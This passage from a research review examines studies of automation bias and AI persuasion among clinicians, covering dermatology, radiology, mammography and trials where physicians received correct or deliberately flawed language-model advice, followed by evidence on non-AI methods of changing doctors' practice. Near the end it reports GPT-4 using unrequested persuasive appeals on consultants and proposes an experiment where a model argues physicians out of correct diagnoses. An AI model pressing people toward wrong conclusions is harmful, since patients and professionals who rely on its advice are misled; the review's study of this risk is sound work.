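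In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, Zewe reports that the most deferential people were also the worst at the task without AI. This is informative for laypeople, among whom the deferential group started at 65.8 per cent accuracy and the others at 72.5. For physicians, it nearly follows from the definition of "deferential", since those who know least are the most likely to miss every case where the AI is wrong.

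The preprint shows a less consistent pattern than Columbia DBMI describes when it writes that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential. The difference was only 4 points for those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points for those with more than 20 years, and chance could explain either of these smaller differences.

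People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease were about 7 points less deferential. People who did better on three short reasoning puzzles unrelated to medicine were also less deferential. Some of this resistance to deferring may therefore come from a general habit of checking one's first thought, which laypeople could also have.

There is also some doubt about who the physicians were. Xu and colleagues recruited them through hospitals and several online medical platforms. The statistical tables for the 153 physicians include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant either gave a false age or was not a physician.

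### Does it matter who answers first?

The physicians in the dermatology study seemed to resist the AI's influence when they made a diagnosis before seeing its answer. A doctor who consults a chatbot before thinking about the patient has no diagnosis of their own to defend and may anchor on the AI's.

Among physicians who got GPT-4V's explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the firewall. But each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for other traits, it shrank to 12.1 points, with a margin of error from −4.4 to 28.6. For physicians who got only the diagnosis, the order made almost no difference.

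Seeing the AI first also raised the deferential share among laypeople, by an average of 8.4 points. The adjusted difference was in the same direction for all four kinds of support, though chance could explain each one on its own. The order hardly affected final accuracy in either group, perhaps because the AI was right so often that extra deference helped about as much as it hurt.

Seeing the AI's output first plausibly makes physicians more deferential, but this study doesn't establish that. The possibility matters because persuasion tests usually ask people for their opinion before the conversation starts. If answering first reduces the AI's influence on experts, who have knowledge to draw on, more than its influence on laypeople, these tests will exaggerate how hard experts are to persuade in practice.

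Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This seems like good advice even if the evidence for it is weak, because it takes a few seconds and leaves a record of what the doctor thought.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

Experiments in radiology avoid the floor effect, because even junior radiologists are usually right on the images the researchers choose. They also give everyone the same task. Their weakness is that they include no laypeople, only professionals with more or less experience.

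In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI, then chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

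| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those readings wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. We would expect this pattern if experience helps people check advice. If the very experienced radiologists were just stubborn, they would also have rejected some of the right suggestions.

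The experiment didn't measure how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, though, and the very experienced ones would surely have done better. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have read 75 per cent of those 12 mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced ones 50 per cent. Then wrong suggestions lowered both groups' accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and experience gave no protection beyond a higher initial accuracy.

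Dratsch and colleagues also used a measure that avoids some of this problem. They scored how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high on the scale. The average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. On this measure, experience does seem to have reduced the influence of the advice itself, though the estimates are imprecise because the three groups had only 27 people in total. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs confirming.

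In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm. On some of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

Without AI, readers at all three levels of experience rated about 60 per cent of these scans as unremarkable. When the AI gave a false alarm, that share fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers.

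This is the cleanest evidence that experience protects people against an AI's mistakes. Everyone did the same task and performed about equally well at first, with plenty of room to get worse. But each experience level supplied only 30 ratings, and with nine readers in all, one unusually credulous or sceptical person could change the result for a whole group.

### When experts were no harder to mislead

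A larger experiment found that expertise gave much less protection. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and her colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI.

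Radiologists were 40.1 points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, compared with 37.5 points for the other physicians. By this measure, training in radiology did not make physicians less susceptible to the advice. In the study's log-odds model, right advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis about elevenfold for radiologists and sevenfold for the others. On that scale, the advice appears to have influenced the experts more.

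Counting individual physicians gives a different impression. Of the radiologists, 28.3 per cent rejected all the wrong advice, compared with 17.3 per cent of the other physicians, while 27.5 per cent of radiologists and 41.7 per cent of the others misread every case that came with wrong advice. But this measure has the same fault as the deferential label in the dermatology study. Some of those physicians would have misread the X-rays without any advice, and more non-radiologists than radiologists would have done so.

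Every participant saw advice on every case, so we can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. In an invented example, radiologists might score 80 per cent alone, 90 per cent with right advice and 50 per cent with wrong advice. The 40-point gap between right and wrong advice would then consist of 10 points of benefit and 30 points of harm. Other physicians might score 50 per cent alone, 77.5 per cent with right advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. Their gap would be nearly as large, at 37.5 points, but only 10 points of it would be harm. With different scores for working alone, wrong advice could equally harm the radiologists less than the other physicians.

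The radiologists did notice when advice was poor, but that evidently wasn't enough to ensure a correct diagnosis. When rating the advice's quality, they marked wrong advice down two and a half times as much as the other physicians did. They also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians showed no clear tendency to do so. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses.

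In some conditions, using software may reduce the best experts' accuracy the most. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a study in which Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed readings by 50 professionals, who each examined 180 mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. The six most skilled readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower when they used it.

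The skilled readers may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. They also had more correct answers to lose, since they were the ones who would otherwise have spotted the difficult cancers. The dermatology study had the opposite pattern, a floor effect in which physicians with few correct answers had few to lose. The size of the drop is doubtful because the finding rests on six readers and on cut-offs that the researchers estimated from the data. It still shows that a group's average can hide harm to its most skilled members.

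### Do written explanations persuade specialists?

If experts see through fluent explanations, GPT-4V's text should have added little for the physicians. They did gain least from it. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance, so it's too early to tell designers of medical AI that explanations don't help doctors.

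Research on dermatologists suggests that explanations can affect specialists too. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists trusted the system more and felt surer of their own diagnoses when it explained its diagnoses in their terms. Greater trust is useful if the AI is right, but it would also help someone using the AI to persuade them.

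*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a later test with 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations. That gain of 2.8 points is close to the 2.9 points laypeople gained when Xu and colleagues added GPT-4V's explanations to the bare diagnosis. The two studies used different explanations and images, so the match is probably a coincidence, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations work only on laypeople.

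Specialists also varied widely around the average. Explanations improved the accuracy of 34 dermatologists, reduced that of 20 and made no difference to 22. Some of this variation is noise, since each person judged a limited number of images, but a person's profession still seems to be a poor guide to how they will respond.

Xu and colleagues reviewed earlier research on whether medical experience helps people work with AI and found no consensus. In some studies, experience made little difference. Less expert doctors can also gain more when the advice is correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports one such result. An expert who gains little from correct advice may be resisting it or may already have known the answer.

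### Experts who ignored good advice

Experts can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice from a machine, not only by following bad advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, compared laypeople with professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than the laypeople did, which made them less accurate. These professionals worked in national security, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg.

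In Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, participants estimated the probability of an event, such as North America imposing sanctions on a country in response to cyber attacks. They then all received the same advice, but the researchers told half of them that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from a person. Laypeople generally gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

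The professionals probably trusted their own forecasts too much. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues behaved similarly, giving an accurate AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

Only two of the comparisons in the table include laypeople. One gave laypeople and professionals different tasks, and the other tested whether people would accept good advice but not whether they would reject bad advice. None of the experiments instructed an AI to change anyone's mind.

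| Study | Groups | Same task? | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main comparison | 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians | No | Wrong advice hurt laypeople much more, but physicians had little accuracy to lose |
| Xu and colleagues, students | 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians | Yes | Students more deferential, though ignorance could explain some or all of the gap |
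| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists at three levels of experience | Yes | Wrong suggestions misled less experienced radiologists more |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers at three levels of experience | Yes | False alarms swayed inexperienced readers most and very experienced readers not at all |
| *Do as AI say* | 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians | Yes | Advice affected both groups' accuracy about equally, but more radiologists rejected all the wrong advice |
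| Povyakalo and colleagues, as described in *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* | 50 mammogram readers, by skill | Yes | The most skilled readers lost accuracy on difficult cancers |
| Logg and colleagues | Laypeople and national security professionals | Yes | Professionals relied less on good advice and lost accuracy |

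## Trials of language-model advice given to clinicians

Researchers have recently begun measuring how clinicians' answers change when they receive advice written by large language models. These trials come closer to testing persuasion than most of the image-reading experiments, because the advice is often a written argument about a patient instead of a mark on a scan. Physicians give much worse answers after wrong advice than after good advice. It is harder to tell how much of that gap comes from physicians believing something false. A search found no trials in which researchers told a model to change clinicians' minds.

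### Flawed advice for trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a trial of deliberately wrong language-model advice to physicians in the summer of 2025. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared as a preprint that year and later in *NEJM AI*.

In one trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six clinical vignettes. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to check their output. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

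| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference | Margin of error (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

The gaps are 11.6 and 14.4 points without statistical adjustment, so the adjustment somewhat increased the estimated harm. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps with or without the adjustment.

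The two rows amount to one finding, because the reasoning score gave the most credit for the top diagnosis. It also gave credit for plausible alternatives, evidence on each side and sensible next steps. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces clinical-trial registrations, lists 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis, 3 for naming three plausible diagnoses and 3 for next steps. In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the team's entry in a second trial registry, the top diagnosis earned at most 2 points. That lighter weighting would probably have narrowed the gap, because the errors lowered top-diagnosis accuracy more than the overall score.

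In another way, the table understates the effect of wrong advice. Its averages cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors made no difference to the other three, the whole 14-point gap came from half of the cases, and the gap on those was about 28 points. (The errors may have affected the sound cases too. A physician who caught one might have stopped trusting good advice.)

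Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The advice can't have misled physicians who never read it, so those who did must account for the entire 28-point gap on the flawed cases. Among them, the gap would be about 40 points (28 divided by 0.7). This estimate is rough, but it shows how much a trial's result depends on whether physicians must read the advice or may ignore it. In the standard persuasion test on the public, participants agree to a conversation and can hardly avoid the persuader's arguments.

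All of the physicians had 20 hours of training, which did not fully protect them. The trial can't show whether training offers any protection, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

### Harm or lost help?

The physicians in the control group received good advice rather than no advice. The gap between the groups therefore combines persuasion, which is the harm done by flawed advice, with the loss of good advice. The same is true of the chest X-ray experiment by Susanne Gaube and her colleagues.

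gap = (score with good advice − score without advice) + (score without advice − score with flawed advice)

The first bracket measures lost help and the second measures harm. A third group working without any AI would provide the missing number. In the invented example below, each of the trial's two groups has the same score in both scenarios, and only the third group's score differs.

| Score on the flawed cases | Scenario A | Scenario B |
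|---|---|---|
| With good advice | 85 | 85 |
| Without advice | 60 | 80 |
| With flawed advice | 57 | 57 |
| Lost help | 25 | 5 |
| Harm | 3 | 23 |

In scenario A, the cases are hard enough that physicians need help, and with flawed advice they do about as well as they would have alone. In scenario B, they could have managed alone, but the flawed advice leads many of them to abandon a correct answer. A hospital might worry equally about both, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, but only scenario B would suggest that a chatbot can change a physician's mind for the worse.

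Another trial in Pakistan gives a rough idea of which scenario is closer to the truth. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians with similar training, who also had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

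If good advice also raised scores by 27.5 percentage points in the Qazi trial, physicians without any advice would have scored about 57 per cent (84.9 − 27.5). Physicians with flawed advice scored about the same on the flawed cases (84.9 − 28), so almost all of the 28-point gap would come from not having good advice.

That estimate is fragile. Physicians with a model scored 13.5 points higher in the Qazi trial than in the other one, so the cases may have been easier or the marking more generous. If the cases were easy enough for unaided physicians to score 75 per cent, about 18 of the 28 points would be harm. Even if there was no net harm, ChatGPT could have persuaded many physicians, since some may have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with ChatGPT's. The Qazi trial is strong evidence that the quality of AI advice matters to physicians who use it, but it provides only weak evidence about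 how easily AI can argue them out of a correct belief.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Including a group with no explanations let them measure the benefit of correct explanations separately from the harm of misleading ones. For these students, the difference in accuracy between the two came mostly from harm. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

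The misled students also could not rely on their confidence to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. But the result is weak evidence about practising doctors, because novices have few diagnoses of their own to weigh against a fluent explanation.

### The same model, presented three ways

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also included a group without AI, and their participants were specialists. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

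The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One kind gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, a match means that the radiologist's diagnosis was the one GPT-4 put first. Where there is a range, the match rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

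| GPT-4's output | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

Specialists gave GPT-4's wrong answer in about a quarter of cases or about four fifths, depending on how GPT-4 presented it. Lists of five possible diagnoses misled them more often than step-by-step reasoning did, which is surprising because doctors learn to list several possibilities to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning may instead let readers see where GPT-4 went wrong.

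The format may not explain the whole effect, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some mistakes are more tempting than others. For one patient, whose cancer had spread from the eye, the step-by-step output correctly named metastatic melanoma of the eye, while the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first. A radiologist could easily make a similar mistake without AI advice. The researchers could check how often this happens by counting how many participants in the group without AI gave each of GPT-4's wrong answers.

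Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of this. Compared with working alone, seeing the list raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and seeing the bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0, but chance could explain either gain. Seeing step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points. That effect was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. However, this restriction also removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

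The pattern in the study was much the same for radiologists with more than 12 years in the field and those with less. Among radiologists judging cases from their own subspecialty, such as a neuroradiologist reading a brain scan, step-by-step reasoning still raised accuracy by 13 points. Specialists are evidently willing to take advice even in their own subspecialty, at least when it is mostly right.

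### Physicians who answered twice

In the chest-pain study by Goh and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose after they received the AI's advice, from 47 to 65 per cent among the 25 who saw a white man play the patient and from 63 to 80 per cent among the 25 who saw a Black woman. This suggests that physicians readily change their minds, but the before-and-after comparison has no control group. The researchers randomised only which actor each physician saw, which supports their conclusion that the AI's help was about equally useful for both patients.

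The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, so a gain of 18 percentage points is about 0.7 more correct answers per physician. Much of the gain came from the first question, which asked what to do with the patient now. Initially, 12 per cent chose the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62 per cent chose daily low-dose aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26 per cent would have sent the patient home for a week.

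All the physicians read the same prepared answer from GPT-4 for the first two questions, but could query the model freely for the other two. Some pasted in the question, and others challenged the model, such as by asking why it had left out a particular drug. Few physicians in these trials have been able to challenge the model's advice, but the researchers did not compare those who challenged it with those who didn't.

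Two other things could have raised the scores, besides the second chance to answer and a wish to seem open to new technology. The physicians could use any reference source except a language model for their first answers, and some may have consulted one again before their second. GPT-4 also had information that some physicians lacked, because it received a written summary of the heart tracing that described a subtle abnormality, while the physicians saw the tracing as an image. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality.

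A control group could have dealt with most of these problems. Its members might have read a page from a medical textbook, or GPT-4's text with a human author's name on it, and then answered again. Without a control group, we can't know how many answers changed because of what GPT-4 wrote, even if we count the changed answers accurately.

The study also provided little opportunity to test whether physicians would follow wrong advice from GPT-4. When the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT's advice had changed, and it sometimes recommended the stress test, the wrong answer most of the physicians had initially chosen. A physician who consulted it then might have become more confident in that answer, and the study's measure would have recorded no change.

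An earlier trial with a control group found much less benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 and conventional resources with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Either the physicians did not ask GPT-4 the right questions or they did not believe its answers. The chest-pain study's lack of a control group may not be the only reason its results differed, because it mostly tested decisions about what to do next, while this trial tested diagnosis.

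In the second Pakistani trial, trained physicians gained far more from a model, but the model working alone still outscored them by 11.5 points. Training might therefore make physicians more willing to follow a model, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. This is a guess, because none of these trials compared trained with untrained physicians.

Researchers still publish studies without a control group. In one, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, before and after seeing a model's advice. The researchers did not allow textbooks or websites between the two rounds. This kept the physicians from looking up the answers, but it also made the model their only source of help, which is rarely the case in a hospital. Senior and less senior physicians did not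 differ significantly in how much they benefited, but the study was too small to show that they benefit equally, and it left out junior doctors.

### Looking for the AI in doctors' notes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. A large trial in two Chinese hospitals is an exception, and it seems to show that doctors with real patients don't adopt an AI's suggestions at all.

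Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about symptoms for three or four minutes and wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report before seeing the patient. For the other patients, the specialists received only age and sex.

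To find out whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers took 876 of their clinical notes and trained software to tell which ones came from patients who had used the chatbot. The software failed. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.57. About 66 per cent of the notes came from chatbot patients, and with that mix, someone who labelled each note by tossing a coin would also score about 0.57:

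F1 = 2 × 0.66 × 0.5 / (0.66 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57

(The 0.66 is the share of notes labelled "chatbot" that would really be chatbot notes, and the 0.5 is the share of chatbot notes that the coin would find.)

Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". It is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's text. But the researchers had shown the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, so its wording was already unlikely to appear in the notes.

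A changed diagnosis would be much harder to detect this way, because the software looked for features that chatbot patients' notes had in common. Suppose the report changed the diagnosis of one patient in 20. One doctor might write "gastritis" instead of "reflux", and another "asthma" instead of "bronchitis". Each note would look like an ordinary note about gastritis or asthma, and the changed notes would have nothing in common. The software was tested on a third of the notes, including about 190 from chatbot patients, so only nine or ten would contain a changed diagnosis.

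The researchers also compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments separately between the two groups and found no significant differences. But these counts would not show whether a doctor had replaced one diagnosis with another.

Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists. Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. Specialists who valued the diagnoses were probably influenced by them, although some may have valued them just for confirming what they already thought.

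The doctors' diagnoses also agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7 per cent of cases. They disagreed in at most 5.7 per cent, and in the rest the doctor had left nothing to compare. Doctor and chatbot therefore agreed in at least 92 per cent of the cases that could be compared. The doctors may have followed the chatbot, both may have been right, or the standard for agreement may have been generous, since it counted any accepted alternative diagnosis. Such high agreement also means that the chatbot seldom gave doctors a reason to change their minds, so the trial would have been a weak test of persuasion even with a better measure.

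Researchers could also have the control patients talk to the chatbot but hide its reports from the doctors. If doctors agreed more often with the reports they had read, the difference would be the chatbot's influence. This comparison would still miss lessons that doctors applied to all their patients, because the same doctors saw both groups. A doctor who learned from the reports to order a certain test more often, for example, might order it for everyone.

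### How trainees describe it

Doctors tend to say that AI informs them but doesn't sway them. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as GPs in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen stressed that the decision stays with the physician. One, who used AI to look for diagnoses they had not considered, said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

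Other comments cast some doubt on this confidence. Seven trainees described the danger of accepting answers uncritically because they sound plausible, and three of them admitted AI had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Seven thought GPs were especially at risk because they cover a broad field and often have no colleague nearby to ask. One contrasted this with the hospital, where a doctor can call a senior physician.

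Nine participants described forming a view before checking it with AI, the order that Xu and colleagues recommend. But nine also warned of false security, because a doctor who makes a mistake becomes more certain of it when a chatbot makes the same one. One trainee noted that a leading question can produce this agreement, since the chatbot may just confirm the idea in the prompt.

The most common defences were comparing answers with guidelines and relying on their own knowledge. Several trainees recognised that, with the second, they could only catch errors they knew enough to notice. These are self-reports from a small group of volunteers, and in the intensive-care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, what doctors said about the AI's explanations did not predict how closely they followed its advice. The interviews are more useful for suggesting when to expect influence, which is when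 a doctor is working alone and at the limit of their knowledge.

### The missing experiment

In studies of the public, researchers instruct a model to persuade. A search of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no studies in which researchers had told a model to persuade clinicians. It returned only studies of the reverse, in which clinicians' opinions persuade models. The search did not cover lawyers, scientists or other professionals, and it would have missed work published only in journals, so such a study may exist.

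Studies of the reverse case, in which a model is given clinicians' opinions, have much of the design that trials on clinicians lack. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a model first diagnoses a case. The researchers then tell it that either several experienced clinicians or several neighbours with no medical training have settled on a particular wrong diagnosis, and ask it to reconsider. The wrong diagnosis is the same in both versions, so any difference in the model's response comes from the supposed source.

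*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tests whether detailed but fabricated clinical arguments for a wrong answer can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer it has already given. The researchers also vary whether the objection comes from one physician, three physicians who agree or a hospital committee, and whether it claims support from a guideline.

The missing experiment would swap the roles. A physician who has just correctly diagnosed pneumonia would face a model instructed to argue for a blood clot in the lung. The Qazi trial gave physicians wrong recommendations but did not press them to accept any, and about 30 per cent never looked at the recommendations.

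The closest case among professionals comes from business. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group staff that recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Although nobody had asked GPT-4 to persuade them, it appealed to logic, trust and emotion when they questioned its suggestions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, and gave them large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested.

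The researchers classified the persuasive tactics in these replies, but counting a model's tactics doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The consultants were also judging an invented company, so they had no prior knowledge to defend, whereas a cardiologist defending a view about heart disease has years of knowledge about it.

A model instructed to persuade might sway physicians more than the flawed advice in the Qazi trial did, because it could answer their objections one by one. It might also sway them less, because a physician who noticed it insisting on one diagnosis could find it unreliable and stop listening, as they might with a colleague.

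## What changes professionals' minds when no AI is involved

Health services, insurers and drug companies have tried for decades to change how doctors treat patients. Researchers have tested many of their methods in randomised trials that counted real prescriptions and tests. Most of these methods change only a few per cent of decisions, but that doesn't necessarily mean doctors are hard to persuade.

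A visiting pharmacist might change a doctor's belief by convincing them that antibiotics do nothing for bronchitis. A computer prompt might change a habit by getting the doctor to act on something they already believed. An insurer who hints at an audit in a letter changes the doctor's incentives, and the doctor may comply while thinking the insurer is wrong. A doctor convinced by the pharmacist may also keep prescribing antibiotics, because patients expect them and saying no takes time. The trials measured what doctors did rather than what they believed, so we have to infer from each method what it probably changed.

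### Visits from trained educators

Academic detailing is the method most like a persuasive conversation. A trained educator, often a pharmacist, visits doctors at work to discuss the evidence on a treatment. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to drug companies' sales visits. Ideally, the educator finds out what the doctor knows and believes and adapts the presentation accordingly.

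Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) reviewed 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. For prescribing, the visits raised the share of decisions that followed recommended practice by a median of 4.8 percentage points. The results were fairly consistent, and the middle half of the comparisons fell between 3.0 and 6.5 points. For other kinds of care, such as screening tests, the median was 6.0 points, but the results varied much more.

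These points measure the share of patients who got the recommended treatment, not doctors' opinions. A 4.8-point change could mean that about one doctor in 20 switched completely, or that every doctor switched for about one patient in 20. It also doesn't account for the doctors who already agreed. If 60 per cent of patients were getting the recommended drug before the visits, the educators could only change the treatment of the other 40 per cent, and a gain of 4.8 points is 12 per cent of that group.

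Rome and colleagues reviewed studies published from 2007 to 2022 and found a median change of 4.0 points in the 36 most reliable ones. Meetings with individual doctors produced a statistically significant change in 69 per cent of the outcomes measured, compared with 42 per cent for other formats. Visits combined with something else, such as computer reminders, succeeded twice as often as visits alone, so some of the effect attributed to academic detailing may come from these additions. Some of the reviewers are affiliated with Alosa Health, a non-profit that provides academic detailing, but their median is slightly lower than Cochrane's.

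A single short visit can change prescribing. In one of the studies that Rome and colleagues reviewed, educators spent 20 minutes with each of 212 Norwegian GPs, encouraging them to prescribe the painkiller naproxen instead of diclofenac. Monthly diclofenac prescriptions fell by 1.1 to 1.4 per 1,000 inhabitants compared with the country as a whole. The visits were slightly longer than the typical 14-minute conversation in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But in a randomised trial with 72 British practices, one or two visits about antidepressants, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, worked no better than posting the guideline. Swapping one painkiller for a similar one may have been an easier request.

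Academic detailing is the best evidence here that argument can change doctors' beliefs, because the educators give reasons and have no power to punish anyone. Politeness may explain some of the effect, since a doctor may feel obliged to try a suggestion after half an hour with a friendly pharmacist.

### Feedback and local obstacles

Audit and feedback means measuring a professional's practice and showing them how it compares with a standard or with their colleagues' practice. This can change their beliefs, but usually those about their own work. For example, a GP may accept that doctors overprescribe antibiotics and still be surprised to learn that she does too.

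The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) includes 292 randomised trials. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the outcomes improved by 8.6 points or more. The average, which gives larger trials more weight, was 6.2 points. A few large successes can raise an average without affecting the median, so 2.7 points is the better guess for a typical programme. The previous version, with 140 trials, found a median of 4.3 points, according to *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*.

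Feedback tended to work better when a respected colleague the recipient already knew supported it, when it described the recipient's practice rather than the team's, and when it compared the recipient with top performers. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. These patterns come from comparing different trials, though, and health services may repeat feedback most often when the problem is hard to fix.

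Tailored programmes are designed around whatever stops professionals from following a guideline. If GPs don't discuss weight with patients because they have nowhere to refer them, a lecture on obesity won't help, but a list of local services might. These programmes often remove a practical obstacle without trying to change beliefs, unlike the AI-tailored messages tested on the public, which adapt the argument to the person.

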